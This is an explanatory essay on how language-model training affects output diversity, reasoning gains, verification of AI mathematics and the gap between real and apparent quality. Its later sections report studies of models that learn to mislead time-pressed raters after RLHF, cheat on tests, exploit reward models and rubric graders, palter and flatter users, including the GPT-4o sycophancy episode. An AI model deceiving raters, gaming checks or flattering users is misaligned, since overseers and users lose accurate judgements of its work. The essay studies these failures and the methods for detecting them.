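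Less variety isn't always a loss. In a set of programming exercises, over 90% of the decline in variety came from wrong answers disappearing. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline came from correct answers becoming more alike. An AI judge preferred stories by the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the finished models' stories were much more alike. The version trained with only reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety in stories but won just half of its comparisons with the base model. A rater who sees one story at a time can't tell how similar a model's stories are to each other.

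The third possible cause is the raters' taste. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed that people have a "typicality bias", a liking for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* summarises evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. The reward model learns this bias, as it learns any taste that raters share, and collecting more labels doesn't prevent it.

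A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus α log p, where p is its probability under the starting model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives equally good answers shares in proportion to

p^(1 + α/β).

If two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and α is 0.5, raters will choose the more familiar one only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 6, and the familiar answer's share rises from 60% to 92%. Different companies' raters probably find mostly the same things familiar, so this bias could push their models towards the same answers. The bias doesn't easily explain the name Elara, which hardly occurs in novels or on the web. But raters may have liked a conventional kind of story that happened to contain an unusual name.

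The fourth possible cause is preference optimisation itself, which can amplify any small preference among raters, whether or not it comes from familiarity. Suppose 4% of a model's stories are about lighthouses and raters prefer them 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward half a point higher. With the same penalty, lighthouse stories would rise to 86% of the model's stories. A kind of story can therefore become dominant even if it is rare in the training data.

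Errors in the reward can also make chatbots write alike. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. Reward models and AI judges agreed less with the average person when answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed with each other. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since answers that people rate almost the same are hard to rank with any score. Even so, if several companies' reward models share an arbitrary preference between equally good answers, their chat models will favour the same answers.

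An early study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made output less varied than training on demonstrations alone. In OLMo 3 Think, by contrast, most of the loss of variety occurs during training on demonstrations. Both findings can be true because OLMo's demonstrations came from models that had already been through RLHF, and a model trained on their output can copy its lack of variety.

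### A test that would separate the causes

The existing studies each vary one or two of these factors, and most measure how varied a single model's output is rather than how similar different models' outputs are. A better experiment would train several groups of models, changing one factor at a time, and compare outputs within and between groups.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause matters |
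|---|---|---|
| Shared web text | Train base models on separate collections of text, all from before ChatGPT | The models no longer share favourite answers |
| Shared synthetic data | Give each model demonstrations from a different teacher, or from people | Models with different teachers become less alike |
| Raters' liking for the familiar | Use only pairs whose answers are equally probable to the base model | Familiar answers stop gaining ground |
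| Preference optimisation | Keep the method but assign the preference labels at random | Each model still narrows, but to different favourites |

Several causes could act together, so the groups should also combine the changes. Training many base models from scratch would be expensive, but OLMo 3 allows some cheaper tests. Its developers have released versions from after each stage of training, while Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished one. Counting lighthouses in stories from every stage would show when the habit appears. Comparing how often they occur in the preferred and rejected answers would show whether the preference pairs favoured them.

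### What prompting can recover

If the alternatives are still in the model, a different prompt may bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. A chat model also sorted the answers by idea. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers it could assign to a single idea. But the number it couldn't assign doubled, and the rise in the number of distinct ideas from 3.3 to about 4 may be chance. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

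Asking a model for several answers at once may work better, since it tends to give its most likely answer when asked for only one. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 37 different comparisons in the newer models' metaphors for time, and 26 of them occurred only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, deliberately asks for a list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities.

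Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested such methods on the names of characters, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and 13 of the 20 repeated names slightly more often. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but other names became common instead, such as "Hemlock" for Google's Gemma. The models also made up more names. In English, the share of names found in an official US register fell from 52% to 20%.

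The most successful method had the model write a story with blanks for the names and then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among the sets and rejected names that had already appeared too often. This reduced the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the register. The sampling method alone accounted for most of the improvement. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as simply asking for a story. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, showed no significant preference for the new names.

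The method changes only the names, not the plot. It also needs a record of earlier stories, which someone asking a chatbot for one story doesn't have. Switching off a reasoning model's written-out thinking does little to help either. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 Think, its stories became slightly more varied, but on most tasks its answers were as alike as before and often less accurate.

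## Training signals that come from outside the chain

Having many different answers helps only if something can tell which of them are right. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942,

or 94.2%. A program can find the successful attempts by comparing each final answer with the known solution, and the model can then train on them. If the model imitated a teacher that also succeeds 30% of the time, it would learn the wrong solutions along with the right ones and stay at about 30%. Training on only the attempts that pass raises the rate. If each round doubles the odds of success, the rate goes from 30% to 46%, 63% and then 77%, without a better teacher.

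Training a model by checking its answers against an answer key works because the key holds information that the model lacks. Each check gives at most one bit of that information, because the answer is marked either right or wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a check gives 0.88 bits on average. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the average is 0.011 bits, because the verdict is almost always the same. The model therefore learns most from problems that it sometimes solves.

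### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek's R1, is a well-documented example. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers started from a base model without training it on demonstrations, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They instructed it only to write out its reasoning before its answer.

At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. A program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Answers in mathematics had to match a reference answer, and code had to pass a set of tests. As in the group comparison described earlier, the training algorithm subtracted the group's average from each reward, but it also divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts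 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has more influence. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average of the human competitors. Its answers also became steadily longer, and it more often checked its earlier reasoning or tried another approach. Nobody had shown it how to do this, so presumably such attempts succeeded more often and training made them more common. Accuracy rose sharply when the developers doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 training steps.

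The developers used no reward model for these questions because they had found that chat models learn to exploit one in long training runs. They also kept the KL penalty very weak and replaced its reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from the base model.

R1-Zero was not completely independent of other chat models. Its base model trained on web pages that contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the developers acknowledge that it may have learned from them indirectly. Some of the R1 project's checks also involved a model. For one collection of programming problems, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate the tests. The developers discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect solutions, so the final tests still depended on solutions from outside the model.

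The questions covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science. The developers left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct.

### Whether the training creates ability

R1-Zero's base model already got some AIME problems right, so training may have taught it something new or only made it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for greater reliability. They compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p in a single attempt,

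pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 100% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 26%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. But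 R1's 7B student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes better use of the reasoning the base model already has.

One objection is that large numbers of attempts reward lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that measure the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to some of the hardest questions. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of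 25 difficult school problems. Guessing also can't explain their programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

A second objection is that the fault lies in how developers train. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers its chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the paper's model improved its pass@1 on two difficult tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

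When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. R1-Zero's algorithm would get no signal about correctness from such problems, because every attempt in the group gets the same reward. Chen and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1, so training can still make the failed answers less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the standard method provides no signal from the problems that most require new reasoning, and proposes a curriculum to address this.

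Longer training may also help. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained long enough on new kinds of reasoning tasks found solutions that the base model lacked entirely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right about different stages of training. Training first concentrates on solutions that are already likely, which narrows the model's range, and may later raise the probability of promising but unlikely steps.

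Reliability can itself produce something that looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn complex reasoning by getting better at simpler tasks they can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten in only

0.5¹⁰ = 0.001

of its attempts, and would probably fail even with 256 of them. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 35% of attempts.

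The changes from training can be small, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues showed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They had a base model with 4 billion parameters answer 120 AIME problems with its trained version running alongside. The base model wrote each answer, but whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
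|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

When a base model's answers were mixed with tokens from the trained model, about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and they recovered 90.5% of its advantage. Using only the trained model's most likely first word recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, because it kept more of the base model's variety. Each borrowed token also changed what the base model wrote afterwards, and answers became nearly twice as long. Running two models at once takes too much compute for normal use, but the experiment suggests that for this small model, training mostly changed which token it chose at a few points.

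Much of the dispute depends on what counts as new. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is within the base model's range by the pass@k definition, but a user who asks once will almost never see it. There is strong evidence that standard training can narrow a model's range, but the claim that the base model sets a firm upper limit is weaker, since other training methods and longer runs have gone beyond the base model's range in some experiments. Most of these experiments used far smaller models than the ones that now solve research problems.

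### Where checked results stand

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

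Proofs took longer to become checkable. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs for five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and three former winners graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said shortly before that "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" during training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described research-level proofs as hard to verify without experts.

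Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes part of this difficulty. A proof written in Lean states every definition and step so precisely that a computer can check whether each step follows. The result of this check could serve as a verifiable reward, just as the result of a program's test can. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, without using "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

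OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include consequences or alternative proofs of one result, so the manuscripts are not 722 separate discoveries. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

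About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Readers have to rely on ordinary review for the rest, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts.

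Mathematicians cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) disagree about OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematical work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority, which have no Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard speaks of a new era.

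The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Researchers outside OpenAI also can't test Yue and colleagues' claim on these problems, because they would need to run the base model many times. Even so, if a proof of an open problem is correct, the model can't have copied it whole from a teacher model that could already produce it.

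### What a check can miss

Lean checks only the Lean code, which may differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a Lean version with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the code doesn't faithfully translate the paper. For example, the code often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

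A Lean proof can also be correct but prove less than people think. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem, from particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem rules out as a solution on its own. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question.

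Checks on final answers have a similar weakness, because they don't test the reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, and half of its rewarded answers are guesses. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before those guesses. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two possible failures. The written reasoning may have no influence on the answer, or it may not contain enough for a reader to reach the same answer.

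Tests can also reject correct solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and tests check the repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require an error message that the task never mentions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

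A faulty test usually makes the same mistake every time, so a model that trains on it will learn to meet the test's requirements, including those that have nothing to do with good software. If the test instead rejected correct programs at random, training would still work, only more slowly, as long as correct programs passed more often than incorrect ones.

Cheating is a worse problem because it can look like success. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, a model solves it twice and passes the test by cheating eight times. Training on those ten passing attempts would mostly teach it to cheat. Cheating can also make the final model hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3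 hours to over 270, depending on how METR chose to score attempts in which the model had cheated.

### Work without an automatic check

No program can determine whether an essay is good or advice is wise. R1-Zero's training did little for requests for essays or advice, so DeepSeek's developers added demonstrations and, in a final stage of reinforcement learning, reward models. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference.

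| Test | Scored by | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answer check | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer check | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | Program | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | AI judge | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | AI judge | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage of R1's training raised the two scores from AI judges by 17 and 25 points but hardly changed mathematics or science scores. R1 also followed precise instructions better, so some of the improvement was real by an independent standard. But its developers used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward.

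Rubrics offer a way to bring in more outside knowledge. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a chat model grades answers against the list. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and gᵢ is 1 when the grader considers it met and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For a question about sudden chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for a list of other danger signs and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7.

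The doctor uses medical knowledge to list what matters in an answer. The grader then only has to recognise whether the answer contains each item, which is usually easier than deciding which of two answers is better. A rubric is also more specific than the general principles used in Constitutional AI, because it is written for one prompt. But it covers only what its author thought of, so an answer could meet every criterion and still recommend a dangerous medicine.

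The grader's own preferences can still affect the score wherever a criterion leaves room for interpretation. Under "clear language", for example, it may favor lists or long answers. Even a factual criterion can be exploited. Suppose 5% of a model's answers claim to cover all the danger signs without naming them, and the grader wrongly gives them the 3 points. Those answers then score 0.3 more than equally good answers that make no such claim. With the same KL penalty as in the lighthouse stories example, reinforcement learning could raise the share of these answers from 5% to about 51%.

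A stricter criterion, such as one that names each danger sign separately, would leave less room for this trick. Experts can also mark a sample of answers and compare their marks with the grader's, criterion by criterion. Where the marks differ, the developer can see which line of the rubric to rewrite, whereas a reward model's single score doesn't show where the model went wrong.

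## Telling real quality from apparent quality

An expert's marks can expose a faulty grader, but experts make mistakes too, especially when they are rushed or like an answer's style. It therefore helps to decide what counts as a genuine improvement, since each definition suggests a test. A genuine improvement could mean that the model's answers are right more often, that it has an ability it can use on unfamiliar tasks, or that its answers are better for reasons other than presentation.

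An outside check tests whether an answer is right without relying on the opinion of a rater or an AI judge, as with verifiable rewards. If raters supply both the training signal and the final measurement, a model that has learned to please raters will do well on both.

The new-task test measures whether the ability holds on tasks that the training data didn't cover. Outsiders can rarely search that data, but they can use problems written after training ended or questions from unpublished research.

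In the expert test, both models write in the same style, and experts with enough time to check the answers judge whether one model's are still better. The test is expensive, but it is useful for most essays and advice, which have no known solution to compare with.

A model that has memorised a benchmark's solutions passes the outside check on that benchmark but fails the new-task test. Recent gains in mathematics and programming do best on the outside check. Crowd workers liked the answers of the 2023 imitation models about as much as ChatGPT's, but those models failed the outside check on factual questions.

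### Whether preference can be the quality

One could object that these tests don't measure what matters when a request is about tone, prose or personal advice. If a woman asks for a warmer version of a birthday message and prefers the second draft, no hidden fact can prove her wrong. On this view, an informed user's preference is what makes an answer good, and different users can rightly prefer different answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a related point about ChatGPT's personality, that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can’t capture every preference".

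There is also some evidence that users' choices depend on the models' ability. In a working paper on votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in the models' intelligence, and the share is 71% for coding.

Users can judge the quality of an answer when they can see everything that matters in it. A woman who asks a chat model for a resignation letter can tell whether it sounds polite, but unless she knows some employment law, she can't tell whether one of its sentences will cost her a bonus. If she asks for advice, she may not see the result of following it until months after she has rated the answer.

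On this view, the preference must be informed, so a user's first reaction doesn't count if she would change her mind after checking the facts or following the advice for a week.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated real from apparent quality by comparing people's verdicts on a model's answers with the correct solutions, before and after the model was trained on human feedback (RLHF).

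In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. The raters, 35 experienced readers from Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. All raters earned more for correct verdicts.

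The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they gave the reward when a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This was meant to imitate the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

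| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares verdicts on the same questions. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

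After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers, and raters found its made-up evidence more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and often passed every test a rater thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the true answers, its accuracy rose and its mistakes misled people far less often.

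The reading results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred tokens during training. For 86 to 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't have recognised a correct answer. The chat model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When the critics repeated the training, the chat model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

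They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model by switching to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, giving both models the whole story and having the chat model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference.

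Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Many raters do work like that, but a person with three minutes can still check something against the story, which this reward model couldn't do without access to it.

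The critics didn't repeat the study with human raters, so they haven't refuted its main observation that people under time pressure approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. It is less certain that well-built training would produce such a model, and the programming experiment is the better evidence that it could. That experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there.

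*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extended the question from wrong answers to misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced much more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). An answer full of paltering could pass an outside check on every fact in it, and only an attentive expert would notice what it left out.

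### Separating style from content on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. By its own count, Arena has more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Wen and colleagues say such voters are often untrained and spend perhaps a minute on each comparison.

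LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site, began with two puzzles: why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low. The group's answer was a method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))).

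Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the effect of style on voters. For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more than the difference between 500 and 520.

Suppose that A wins 45% of the comparisons in which both answers are equally long, and 60% of those in which its own answer is three times as long. With equal lengths z is zero, so

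β_A − β_B = log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20.

With 600 tokens against 200, z is 0.5, and the expression in the inner brackets must equal log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. The effect of length, γ, is therefore (0.41 + 0.20) / 0.5, or about 1.2. If A nearly always writes the longer answer, the ordinary ranking puts A first, but the style-controlled ranking puts B first.

The real calculation covers all the models at once and includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages as well as length, which had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

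Li and colleagues warn that style control relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate, so correcting for length can remove some real quality along with the style. The list of style features is also open-ended, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone. Style control doesn't make voters check facts, so it supplies only half of the expert test.

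Sources differ on how careless the voters are. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has a commercial interest in the answer, looked at 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If that were typical, the votes would be about as reliable as coin tosses, which is hard to reconcile with Caoui's estimate that they reflect ability.

### Choosing the version that wins votes

Even careful voting wouldn't make a leaderboard reliable if companies could choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

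In a test of the advantage of submitting several entries, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, so even these small differences can move a model several places.

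LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that testing 50 versions added about 11 points after 3,000 votes and said that further votes would remove this benefit. It also said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. For models with more than ten private versions, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

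A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are well known, the typical random error in a score is about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical copies would then score about 14 points too high on average. The paper's simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, objects that the simulations mixed luck with real differences between versions and that their result depended on an arbitrary choice of spread.

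If the versions do differ, more votes won't remove the advantage of choosing among them. LMArena considers this a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model, but the best model here is the one voters like most. In April 2025, LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such a model can get a high score from genuine votes even if it is better only in apparent quality.

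Singh and colleagues also tried something close to the new-task test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of Arena data each time, and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
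| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Familiar prompts may explain some of the gain in practice, since 7.3% of the Arena's December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January. LMArena objected that an AI judge scored this experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen with human votes.

MMLU isn't an ideal comparison either, since a model could get better at answering all kinds of chat prompts without gaining any knowledge. Having experts rate its answers to chat prompts from another source would have been a fairer test of whether the improvement was specific to the Arena.

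### Approval and flattery

Training a model on users' approval can reward it for agreeing with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth, was a general property of models trained with RLHF. In preference data from Anthropic, raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful.

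The same thing happened publicly to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company published no experiment that tested each change separately, so it is uncertain how much the button-based reward contributed.

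Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

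OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). This is compatible with the view that quality is what people prefer, since users' feedback after the release helped reveal the problem. But in that case, the preference that matters is the one people have after using a model for some time, which a thumbs-up on a single reply measures poorly.

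OpenAI also had no pre-release test for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a definition that could serve as one. It takes prompts that imply a false belief and measures how often the model agrees:

S = average of A(x, y),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If a model answers 200 such prompts ten times each and agrees in 300 of the 2,000 answers, S is 15%. Because the facts are known in advance, this is an outside check. It would miss a reply that praises someone's plan to quit a job on impulse, since such a plan needn't involve any false belief. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

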